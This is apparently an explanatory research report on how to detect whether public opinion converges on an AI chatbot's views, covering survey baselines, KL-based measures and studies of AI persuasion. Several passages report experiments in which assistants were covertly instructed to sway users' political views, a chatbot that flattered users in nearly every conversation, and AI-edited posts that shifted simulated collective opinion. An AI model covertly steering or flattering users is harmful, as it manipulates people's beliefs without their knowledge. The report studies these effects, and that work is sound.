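Developers train models on human writing, so a model can resemble the public without having influenced anyone. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models with the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about politics, religion and ethics. On 75 questions that appeared in three successive waves of the survey, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to the latest wave than to the earlier two. Interviewers had finished nearly all of that wave before ChatGPT's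 release, so almost none of the respondents could have been copying it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models match the latest wave best because the people who rate models' answers during training hold present-day views and because recent text is easier to collect.

The result has some weaknesses. The prompt asked each model to estimate how people would answer, which tests its knowledge of public opinion more than the views it expresses to users. The researchers also compared waves only for countries whose latest wave the model already matched fairly well, which may have favoured that wave.

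Still, this could mislead a monitor. Suppose the city holds a long public consultation on the tram in 2024, and the share of residents answering "neither" rises from 20% to 30%. The training data for a model released in 2025 includes the consultation, so the model often answers "neither" too. An analyst who compares this model with surveys from 2023 and 2025 will find that residents' opinions moved closer to the model's answers, although the change happened before the model existed.

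Recording the model's answers before the first survey rules this out, but the answers and later changes in opinion could still have a common cause. Suppose young residents write most of the online text about the tram, and the model reflects their views. As they come to make up more of the adult population, the city's opinions will move toward the recorded answers even if the company has shut the model down.

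### People prefer models that agree with them

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The topics included higher taxes on the rich and whether space exploration is worth the money. The researchers randomly chose which side the model argued. Participants trusted the model more when it argued for what they already believed, and rated it as more competent, warmer and more persuasive.

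Participants couldn't choose their assistant, so the experiment shows what they liked but not which product they would have used. But if people do act on this preference, a chatbot's users will tend to share its views from the start. Suppose half the city supports the tram, and 30% of supporters but only 10% of opponents subscribe to a chatbot that favours it. Even if the chatbot changes no one's mind, three-quarters of its subscribers will support the tram, compared with 44% of everyone else.

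This sorting doesn't affect the citywide percentages, but it misleads an analyst who compares users with non-users, or who follows one product's users while people switch to and from it.

On average, Eder and colleagues' participants moved 0.2 points toward the model's side on a five-point scale. Those who had disagreed with the model beforehand moved more. Part of that difference may be due to chance, since people who give unusually extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones the next time. If the difference is real, the people whose opinions are closest to their chatbot's may be the ones it has influenced least.

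### News moves the public and the model together

A tram derails in a nearby city, and some supporters become unsure. The next version of the chatbot, trained on text that includes the news coverage, also gives more cautious answers. Fixing the model distribution in advance removes the chatbot's change from the comparison, but not the change in residents' opinions. If the recorded model's answers were already cautious, the accident alone will bring residents' opinions closer to them.

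ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, three weeks after the American midterm elections, so a change in political discussion after that date could have come from either event. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studied how the release affected Reddit's largest political forum, using 6.9 million posts and comments. The study compared the three months before and after the release with the same months a year earlier, to remove seasonal patterns. It scored each comment from −1 to 1 by how much its phrases resembled those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

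Relative to the previous year, liberal authors' comments became more liberal by 0.003, and conservative authors' comments became more conservative by about the same amount. The shifts are small, but most comments score close to zero, and Wang and colleagues calculate that a shift of this size would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. They also repeated the analysis with false release dates, which tests for other causes. If the elections or a longer trend had caused the shift, it should also have appeared at some of the earlier dates, and it didn't.

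But the baseline is flawed because the researchers labelled authors as liberal or conservative using comments from June to November 2021, and the last three of those months are also the "before" period of the comparison year. An author with no real leaning might happen to use a few Democratic phrases that autumn, and the researchers would label her a liberal. When her comments returned to neutral that winter, she would seem to move right. A year later, her comments would be neutral both before and after ChatGPT's release. Subtracting the earlier move to the right from no change would make her seem to have moved left.

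The same thing would happen in reverse to authors labelled conservative. The effect would be strongest among people who rarely post, because labels based on a few comments are less reliable, and the study found the largest shifts in this group. False dates might not expose the problem, because it arises where the labelling period ends, exactly a year before the release. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the larger shifts to infrequent posters relying more on ChatGPT. These users' comments did become longer and more predictable, as AI-written text tends to be. Both explanations could be partly right.

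Release dates are still useful, because users don't choose when they happen, and an analysis of the WildChat conversations relies on them too.

### The mix of users can change when nobody's opinion does

Suppose 30% of younger residents and 50% of older ones answer "neither" to a question about the tram, and "neither" is also the model's most common answer. When the chatbot is new, 80% of its users are younger, so 34% of users answer "neither". Two years later half its users are older, and the figure is 40%. The share giving the model's answer has risen six points because the mix of users changed, even though no resident has changed their view.

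Weighting both surveys to the same age mix would fix the problem in this example. But weighting can correct only for characteristics that the survey records, and interest in technology or politics might matter more than age.

Counting texts instead of people creates a similar problem. On Reddit, the typical frequent author posted about 50% more after ChatGPT's release. If the most partisan authors increased their posting most, the average comment would become more partisan even if no individual author did. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using each author's average and found the same pattern. They also warn that their results describe what people posted and can't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

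### Five possible baselines

| Baseline | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A survey from before people used AI | Opinion would have stayed where it was | News or generational change would have moved it anyway |
| A projected trend | Opinion would have kept moving at the same rate | Trends change, and errors in old surveys grow when extended |
| Non-users | Users would have changed as much as non-users did | The groups may respond differently to events, and users influence non-users |
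| The same people earlier | Each person would have kept the same opinion | Events and ageing change individuals too |
| Random assignment | Only chance separates the groups | It measures only the difference between the groups, and misses influence that reaches both |

A projected trend needs only old surveys, but it is often very imprecise. Suppose the share answering "neither" was 16% in 2018, 18% in 2020 and 20% in 2022. Extending the line gives 24% for 2026. If the 2026 survey finds 26%, only two of the six points gained since 2022 are above the trend and might be due to the chatbot. But if each old survey had 1,000 respondents, the projection has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the true rise above the trend could easily be zero or as large as the whole six points.

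Interviewing the same people again removes the effect of changes in the mix of users, but not the effect of news. Comparing users with non-users removes the effect of news that influences both groups equally, but not the differences that led people to become users. The two approaches work better together, as the calculation at the end of this section shows.

On 31 March 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until regulators lifted the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) measures how this affected software developers by comparing Italians with developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. The Italians hadn't chosen to stop using ChatGPT, so selection bias is much less of a concern than usual. But the paper notes that the countries' developers may still have differed in ways that bias the estimate. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects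 of Generative AI* (2024), another study of the ban, notes that rival chatbots and OpenAI-powered coding tools remained available, and that programmers had several ways around the block.

A ban would be less useful for measuring a model's effect on opinions than its effect on work. A programmer who loses an assistant may slow down the same day, but a resident whom a chatbot persuaded before the ban may keep the new opinion after it starts.

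### Non-users read what users write

People who never use a chatbot may still read dozens of posts a day that others wrote with one. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve or draft posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The edited versions still tended to shift in one direction, for example toward gun control and against atheism.

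They then built a mathematical model of how these shifts spread. Each person has an opinion from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At every step, people combine their original opinion with the opinions in the posts they read:

new opinion = w × original opinion + (1 − w) × average opinion in the posts

Here w is stubbornness, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the AI edits everyone's posts, moving each one a fraction e of the way toward a fixed position. The one-off bias is the average change from editing posts that express people's original opinions. If everyone is equally stubborn, and people exert as much influence overall as they receive, the long-run shift in average opinion is:

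long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − w) ÷ (w + (1 − w) × e)

Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, and the AI moves every post 10% of the way toward 0.60. The one-off bias is then 0.02. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the long-run shift is 0.038, or 1.9 times the one-off bias. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the shift is 0.095, or 4.7 times the one-off bias. The shift grows because people absorb the edited posts and write new ones that reflect their changed opinions, and the AI edits those too.

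Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, with 60% of users letting Gemma 3 edit their posts. They based the size of the edits on how Gemma had changed real posts. On abortion, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the largest ratio across a range of settings. More stubborn populations shifted less. The changes of opinion were simulated, and nobody has yet measured this amplification among people.

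Under the model, non-users are a poor baseline. An edit changes what a user's readers see but has no direct effect on the user's own opinion. Users and non-users who read similar posts therefore shift by the same amount, so subtracting one group's shift from the other's gives zero, however far the whole network has moved.

Real users also read the chatbot's replies, so they would probably shift more than non-users, and the comparison would then hide only part of the effect. Suppose the chatbot moves its users six points toward "neither", and those users' posts move non-users two points. If half the city uses it, the average resident moves four points. An analyst who assumes that non-users are unaffected will subtract their two points from the users' six and estimate an effect of four points on users, or two points for the average resident.

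The Reddit data may show such spillover. Comments became less hostile after ChatGPT's release, including those a detector classified as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that people adapted to a politer forum, though the detector will also have missed some AI-written comments.

### Assigning chatbots at random

Random assignment controls for selection, news and changes in the mix of users, because only chance determines which group someone is in. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters from three American states a custom-built assistant for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly selected some participants and instructed the assistant to argue against those people's views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.

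Eight weeks later, these participants had moved in the intended direction by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale) compared with people whose assistant had no such instruction. In the final survey, a single openly persuasive conversation moved another randomly chosen group by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The effect is small partly because 40% of the first group never encountered a mention of basic income. The experiment adjusts for this by dividing the effect by the difference in exposure. Assignment raised the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the adjusted effect is 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07. That is still far below 0.36, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a whole conversation.

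The comparison group also used an AI assistant, so the experiment isolates the effect of the hidden instruction. This detail matters most for a monitor because, if ordinary chatbots are making everyone's opinions more alike, that influence reached both groups and cancelled out in the comparison. The participants were also scattered across three states and probably seldom read one another's posts, so the experiment couldn't detect much spillover.

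Researchers could measure the influence of ordinary chatbots by offering free subscriptions to a random half of a group of non-users. This would be more practical than randomly keeping some people off chatbots for months, which few would agree to. The difference in opinion between the two halves, divided by the difference in the share who use a chatbot, would estimate the effect on people who took up the offer. Offering subscriptions to whole towns chosen at random would also capture some of the spillover, at least where people mostly talk to their neighbours.

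### The same agents, left alone

Researchers can run software agents twice from the same starting point, which is impossible with people. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, used this to measure how much variety agents lose by talking to each other. They gave 25 agents, all driven by the same small language model, roles such as nurse or shop owner and opinions balanced around neutral. The agents discussed a contested topic, such as immigration or abortion, for ten rounds. In a solo run, the same agents saw only their own previous replies. Both runs used the same first round, so they began with the same variety.

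A different model then rated each reply from −1 to 1, and the researchers calculated the variance of these ratings. The table shows averages over 36 combinations of model, topic and random seed. The last column averages each run's percentage loss.

| | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Each agent reads about six others | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
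| Two loosely connected communities | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Every agent reads all the others | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

Groups ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs, so discussion clearly reduced variety. Averaged over the three networks, variance fell by 0.46 in the groups and by 0.25 among agents left alone, so discussion accounts for a little less than half of the groups' loss. Without the solo runs, the researchers would have attributed the whole loss to discussion.

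Almost all of the drop in variance among the solo agents occurred between the first and second rounds, when it fell from 0.573 to 0.315. Fadel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have drifted toward the model's own biases. The prompts may also have contributed, because only the first one told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned position. A projected trend would have been useless here, because a straight line through the first two rounds falls below zero by round four, and variance can't be negative.

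These results concern AI agents, not people. Any pull from the underlying model also affects the solo agents, so comparing the two runs measures only the effect of discussion. A monitor of the model's influence would need a baseline without that pull. The design is otherwise a good example to follow, because the two runs have the same starting point and differ in only one respect.

### Subtracting a comparison group

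With people, the closest practical substitute is often a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among users. It relies on the parallel trends assumption described in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), which here means that the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups if neither had used the chatbot.

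Suppose a company launches a chatbot in the city, and an analyst records its answers about the tram that week. Surveyors interview the same residents just before the launch and again a year later, by which time some of them use the chatbot. During the year, an independent report finds that the tram's costs and benefits are about equal. The figures below are invented, with shares given as percentages and KL calculated using natural logarithms.

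| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Neither | Support | Strongly support | KL(group, model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users before | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.473 |
| Users after | 15 | 18 | 32 | 19 | 16 | 0.246 |
| Non-users before | 26 | 22 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 0.602 |
| Non-users after | 22 | 20 | 26 | 17 | 15 | 0.384 |
| Baseline for users | 16 | 18 | 30 | 19 | 17 | 0.282 |
| Model | 5 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

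Users' KL to the model fell by almost half, from 0.473 to 0.246. If the chatbot caused the whole drop, that would suggest about 30% of users adopted its answers in the model's proportions. But non-users moved in the same direction, with the share answering "neither" rising by 10 points. To estimate where users would have been without the chatbot, the analyst adds the change in each answer's share among non-users to the users' original share. For "neither", this gives 20 + 10 = 30%.

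The resulting baseline has a KL of 0.282, so most of the fall, from 0.473 to 0.282, would have happened anyway. The chatbot could account for only the remaining 0.036, or 16% of the original fall. This corresponds to about 7% of users adopting the chatbot's answers, rather than 30%.

The analyst could instead subtract one group's fall in KL from the other's. KL fell by about 0.23 among users and 0.22 among non-users, a difference of only 0.01. The two methods disagree because non-users started further from the model, and the same change in percentage points reduces KL more for a group that starts further away. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that trends that are parallel on one scale are generally not parallel on another. The main exception is when assignment to the groups is effectively random. Otherwise, the analyst should choose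 the scale before seeing the results. Percentage shares are easier to interpret, and the analyst can use older surveys to check whether the two groups' shares used to move in parallel.

The remaining effect is also hard to detect, because it is only two points for "neither". With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be nearly four points, even if 60% of people stuck to their earlier answer and the rest answered like new respondents. Detecting a true difference of two points would take about 7,000 people in each group.

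A larger survey cannot correct for spillover either. Suppose that seven of the 10 points non-users gained on "neither" came from the independent report and three came from posts that users wrote with the chatbot's help. The correct baseline for users would then be 27%, and the chatbot's effect on them would be five points instead of two.

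## Have people's opinions been found to converge on a model's?

Several randomised experiments have found that people's opinions move toward a model's after they use it. There is much less evidence on whether those opinions also become more alike, and it gives little sign that AI has this effect. In the largest analysis of real conversations, the variety of users' messages fell in some cases and rose in others.

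### Experiments in which the average moved

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The other two had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one of these groups, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad. Everyone later answered a survey question on the same topic.

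Both the posts and the survey answers shifted considerably toward the assistant's side. The survey answers are better evidence that opinions changed, because people can post a view they don't hold.

The assistant was much more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot. In early trials it tended to switch sides when a participant argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a hidden instruction before the participant's latest sentence to prevent this. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the researchers surveyed attitudes only after the writing task, so the data can't show which individuals changed their minds.

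The two assistants shifted people's opinions in opposite directions, so a city whose residents were split between them would probably become more divided, as in the earlier example of two parties with different chatbots.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 participants in the United States used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed with a statement, then read an AI-written comment and adjusted the slider. They couldn't leave it at 50, so everyone had to take a side. The comments supported and opposed people's initial views equally often, which fixed their initial agreement with the AI at 50.0%. Agreement rose to 65.2% after they read the comments.

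That rise is equivalent to about 30 switches of side for every 100 opposing comments, after subtracting cases where people turned against a comment that had supported them. Across opinions and factual claims, detailed responses in a moderately confident tone had the largest effect. Highly confident responses changed how strongly people held their beliefs but led fewer people to switch sides.

The same number of persuasive comments could make a city's opinions more alike or leave the percentages unchanged, depending on whether everyone heard the same argument. Suppose residents are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, and a chatbot argues for "yes" with everyone. If 30.4% of opponents switch, 65.2% of residents end up on "yes", and the chance that two residents differ falls from 50% to 45%. If the chatbot instead argues against whatever each resident believes, equal numbers switch in both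 directions and the city stays evenly split.

In both experiments, the researchers chose which side the AI would take. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the AI isn't assigned a side. They asked 616 people in the UK how far feminism has gone, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Three groups then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers told the chatbot to maintain one position in the first group and the opposite position in the second, and gave it only the topic in the third. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI.

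The chatbot moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough", compared with the control group, even when it had no assigned position. It moved them 0.96 points when assigned that position, but only 0.38 points toward "too far" when assigned the opposite one. The chatbot flattered or accommodated people in nearly every conversation, but this didn't predict who changed their mind.

The experiment covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and it measured opinions immediately afterwards. The eight-week experiment on universal basic income found a much smaller effect from occasional persuasive remarks in everyday use, so it would be unwise to estimate the effect over a year by multiplying the 12-minute effect by the number of conversations people have.

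### The average can move without a loss of variety

Frantzi and colleagues report enough detail to check whether people also became more alike.

| | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.57 | 4.35 | 2.50 | 2.72 |
| No assigned position | 4.60 | 4.05 | 2.74 | 2.88 |
| Assigned "not far enough" | 4.79 | 3.66 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
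| Assigned "too far" | 4.90 | 5.07 | 2.77 | 2.90 |

The spread of opinion didn't fall in any group. It rose by 0.14 among people whose chatbot had no assigned position and by 0.22 in the control group. The difference between those rises is smaller than its standard error (about 0.13), so there is no clear evidence that the chatbot affected the spread.

In the third row, the spread of opinions ended up where it had started, even though the people who disagreed most with the chatbot moved furthest toward it. According to the paper's regression estimates, this movement alone would have reduced the standard deviation from 2.73 to about 2.1. But people responded differently enough to the conversation to offset that reduction. The standard deviation of the individual changes was 1.84 points, twice as large as in the control group.

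Persuasion can therefore reduce variety by drawing people toward one position, but it can also increase variety because some people change their minds completely and others not at all. An analyst who saw only that the average had shifted by more than a point could easily assume that opinions had become more alike.

### Did AI make discussion groups more alike?

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, measured convergence, though not toward a model's opinion. They assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three to discuss a policy question, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, each member of some groups spent seven minutes reflecting on their views with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. Members of other groups wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and members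 of the remaining groups watched an unrelated video.

Participants rated the policy from 1 to 7 before the activity, after it and after the discussion. The researchers measured convergence by the fall in each group's range, the gap between its highest and lowest ratings.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in a person's rating during the activity | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
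| Fall in the group's range during the discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Average change in a person's rating from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Li and colleagues suggest that reflecting with the chatbot may prepare people to reach a deeper consensus. Their significance tests show that the range narrowed under each condition, but not that it narrowed more with the chatbot. The p-value for the video groups implies a standard error of about 0.14. If the figure for the chatbot groups is about as precise, the difference of 0.19 between the two figures has a standard error of about 0.20, so it could easily be due to chance.

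The fall in range also covers only the discussion. Before it began, people who used the chatbot had changed their ratings more than the others, which could have widened or narrowed the range. By the end, the average person had changed about as much under all three conditions, so the chatbot seems to have affected when people changed their minds more than how much.

Agreement within small groups doesn't guarantee agreement across a population, either. In the 88 groups without people from opposing sides, members became more extreme during the discussion. Their average distance from the midpoint of the scale rose from 2.08 to 2.39, out of a maximum of 3. It hardly changed in the mixed groups. If this happens in like-minded groups on each side of an issue, the population can become more polarised even as people grow closer to those they talk to.

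AI can also change whom people talk to. The main experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) took place in July and August 2025. Participants discussed a controversial topic in small online groups for four three-minute rounds and could switch groups between rounds. Some received no help, while others received suggested messages from GPT-4o that they could send, edit or ignore. In one version, the suggestions firmly expressed the participant's own view. In the other, they also acknowledged other group members' views and looked for common ground.

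The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. Compared with no assistance, suggestions that took account of other people's views significantly reduced this correlation, by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. Suggestions that expressed only the participant's own view had no significant effect. In a later experiment, simply instructing people to look for common ground had no detectable effect.

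Groups became more diverse mainly because people moved between them, and hardly at all because people changed their minds. Only 6.4% of the 711 participants across both experiments ever changed their recorded opinion. How much someone used the AI was also unrelated to the change in distance between their opinion and others'. A monitor that measured variety within each online forum could therefore show a change when people had only moved between forums and nobody's opinion had changed.

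The suggestions made up 37% to 45% of messages in the AI conditions, and people sent 96% of those they adopted without editing them. Even so, Huq and colleagues found little movement in recorded opinions. This finding should be read cautiously because participants talked for only 12 minutes and updating an opinion was optional. The AI also tailored its suggestions to each person's existing view instead of promoting one position to everyone, as a chatbot that was causing homogenisation might.

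### A simulation of longer discussions

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions about 50 controversial statements. Language models played both the people and the AI adviser, so the results are predictions about how people might behave, not evidence of how they do behave.

The simulated people rated each statement from 1 to 5 over several rounds. The researchers compared the final average with the average from discussions without an adviser. In groups with varied backgrounds, a neutral adviser with no information about the user changed the average by 0.07 points. An adviser told to disagree changed it by 0.12 points, or by 0.21 if it also had a profile of the user. Giving the adviser only the user's previous answer didn't increase its influence.

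Neutral advisers made a larger difference in groups of similar people, 0.12 points compared with 0.07. Grisold and Schneider suggest that these advisers interrupted a process in which like-minded people push each other toward extremes. If so, a shared model could make such groups more moderate.

Chance may be a simpler explanation for some of this difference. The researchers averaged the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, so random variation could only increase the result, much as sampling error increases KL. The groups of similar people had four members and the varied groups had seven, so the smaller groups' averages may have varied more by chance. Comparing two sets of discussions without an adviser would show how large a difference to expect from chance alone.

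The main results also concern average ratings rather than how much opinions vary. Groups could become more alike as their averages move toward the middle, while people within each group still disagree as much as before.

### The lock-in hypothesis

The experiments so far used models that didn't learn from the participants. But over several years, developers could train new models on opinions that earlier models had influenced. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback could make a population converge on false beliefs and become so confident in them that new evidence has little effect.

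In their mathematical model, residents try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the true cost of the tram. In each round, every resident makes an observation with some random error and consults an AI, which combines the residents' estimates and reports the result. Residents treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates. They therefore count some evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

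Confidence here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of someone's estimate. For N − 1 residents and one AI, the rules are:

resident's confidence = confidence from own evidence + λ₂ × AI's previous confidence

AI's confidence = confidence from own evidence + (N − 1) × λ₁ × each resident's previous confidence

Here λ₂ is how much residents trust the AI, and λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives to each resident. Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on one number:

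(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If it is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the estimates are certain not to, however much evidence people collect. With 100 residents, trust of 0.1 in each direction puts the number exactly at 1. In the paper's simulations, estimates approached the truth when it was 0.9, and settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for estimates based only on private evidence. This is presumably a misprint, since those always approach the truth.)

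The proof relies on the spectral radius, which Adams and colleagues used to measure polarisation. Here it describes whether confidence grows or shrinks as it passes back and forth between the residents and the AI. A larger population doesn't automatically cross the threshold, because people may give each source less weight as the number of sources grows. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't depend on human opinions could also counteract the feedback.

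Under these rules, people's best guesses become more alike even when they don't lock in a false belief, because below the threshold everyone approaches the truth. A shrinking spread of best guesses is therefore not a sign of lock-in.

Mean KL between residents is more informative. The equations imply that its expected value, using natural logarithms, equals the share of each resident's confidence that comes from their own evidence. The next table applies this to 100 residents who begin with no information.

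| Trust in each direction | Threshold number | Mean KL after 10 rounds | Mean KL in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI influence) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.01 | 0 |

Without the AI, mean KL stays at 1 because the residents' growing confidence exactly offsets the shrinking gaps between their guesses. Trust of 0.05 reduces mean KL only moderately. With trust of 0.2, residents' own evidence accounts for about 1% of their confidence after ten rounds, and their opinions are almost indistinguishable.

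In principle, then, KL could detect double counting of evidence that a survey of best guesses would miss. But surveys would have to record how uncertain each person is, and the result assumes that people update their beliefs by these rules. The result also applies most naturally to questions with a true answer, which questions of values may not have.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the feedback with 100 agents driven by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents took positions on topics from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority" that, unknown to them, got its views from the group. In a run on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps and were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. This supports the idea that feedback can cause convergence, but agents driven by one language model can also lose variety without any contact, as in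 the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, where agents left alone lost 44% of their variance.

### What the WildChat conversations showed

Qiu and colleagues looked for the feedback in real use by analysing 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users in the WildChat collection. They measured conceptual diversity, meaning the variety of concepts in users' messages, which is different from the variety of users' opinions. Conceptual diversity could fall because people asked about fewer subjects, even if they disagreed about those subjects as much as before.

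The researchers tested whether diversity changed suddenly when OpenAI released new versions of its GPT models. New versions were trained on more recent human data, so the feedback hypothesis predicts that diversity would fall after each release. A gradual change in users' interests would be unlikely to begin exactly on a release date.

Qiu and colleagues report sudden, sustained drops in the diversity of value-laden concepts after new model versions appeared, and describe them as the first real-world evidence of the feedback loop. Overall, though, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people learn to use the models for a wider range of tasks, and leave open how this interacts with lock-in.

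They also caution that confounding factors could have affected the results. A new version can attract different users or encourage existing users to try different tasks. If a version is much better at programming, for example, more messages may be about code, and diversity could fall without any change in what people believe. The collection has only about five conversations per user, which limits how well anyone could follow the same people across versions.

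Even if a new version did cause a drop, that would show only that the model affected what people wrote, not that it had learned their earlier beliefs and reinforced them. Testing that part of the loop would require comparing versions that had learned from recent users with otherwise similar versions that hadn't.

These results justify further study but are weak evidence that opinions have converged. The fall among GPT-4 users and the rise among GPT-3.5 users could reflect differences in the models, their users or the tasks people gave them.

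### Which data could researchers analyse again?

Several of these studies collected enough information to calculate KL or Hellinger distance. None has everything a monitor would need.

| Study | What the measures could show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Distance between the opinions in people's posts and in the assistant's suggestions | People's opinions before they wrote |
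| Wu and colleagues | Distance between people's beliefs about factual claims, before and after | A group without AI, and an AI that took the same side with everyone |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Spread within each group, and distance to the positions the chatbot argued for | The model's own answers on the survey scale, and a later survey |
| Li and colleagues | Spread within and between discussion groups at three points | A model opinion for people to move toward |
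| Huq and colleagues | Spread within and between groups after each round | A model opinion common to all users, and compulsory opinion updates |
| Qiu and colleagues | Distance between users' messages and the model's replies, before and after a release | Users' actual beliefs, and a comparison group |

The voice experiment is probably the best place to start. Frantzi and colleagues plan to publish their survey data once a journal or conference accepts the paper. They used another model to classify the chatbot's position in each conversation as "too far", "not far enough" or neither. An analyst could merge the 11 survey answers into the same three categories, then compare people's opinions with the chatbot's positions. A separate sample of the chatbot's answers to neutral prompts would be a better reference, if researchers can still access the retired model behind it.

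Merging the answers would also reduce sampling error. With 164 people in each of two groups, the plug-in KL between the groups would average about 0.06 with 11 answers and about 0.01 with three, even if their true distributions were identical. The chance that two participants give different answers would be worth calculating on the full scale too, because the standard deviation can miss a loss of variety.

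In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people used a slider to give the probability that each factual claim was true. This gives each person a distribution over "true" and "false", an advantage most surveys lack. Hellinger distance would be safer than KL divergence, which could be infinite when someone chose 0 or 100. For opinions, the slider recorded strength of agreement, which isn't a probability, so the same calculation would be harder to justify.

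Jakesch and colleagues have the most direct data on distance to a model. Human judges labelled sentences from the posts and a sample of the assistant's suggestions as saying that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how closely the posts matched the suggestions. The survey answers could show how closely people's stated opinions matched them too.

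WildChat is by far the largest of these datasets but would take the most work to use. An analyst would have to find messages about the same issue, classify the position each one takes, and discard those that take no position or don't express the user's own view.
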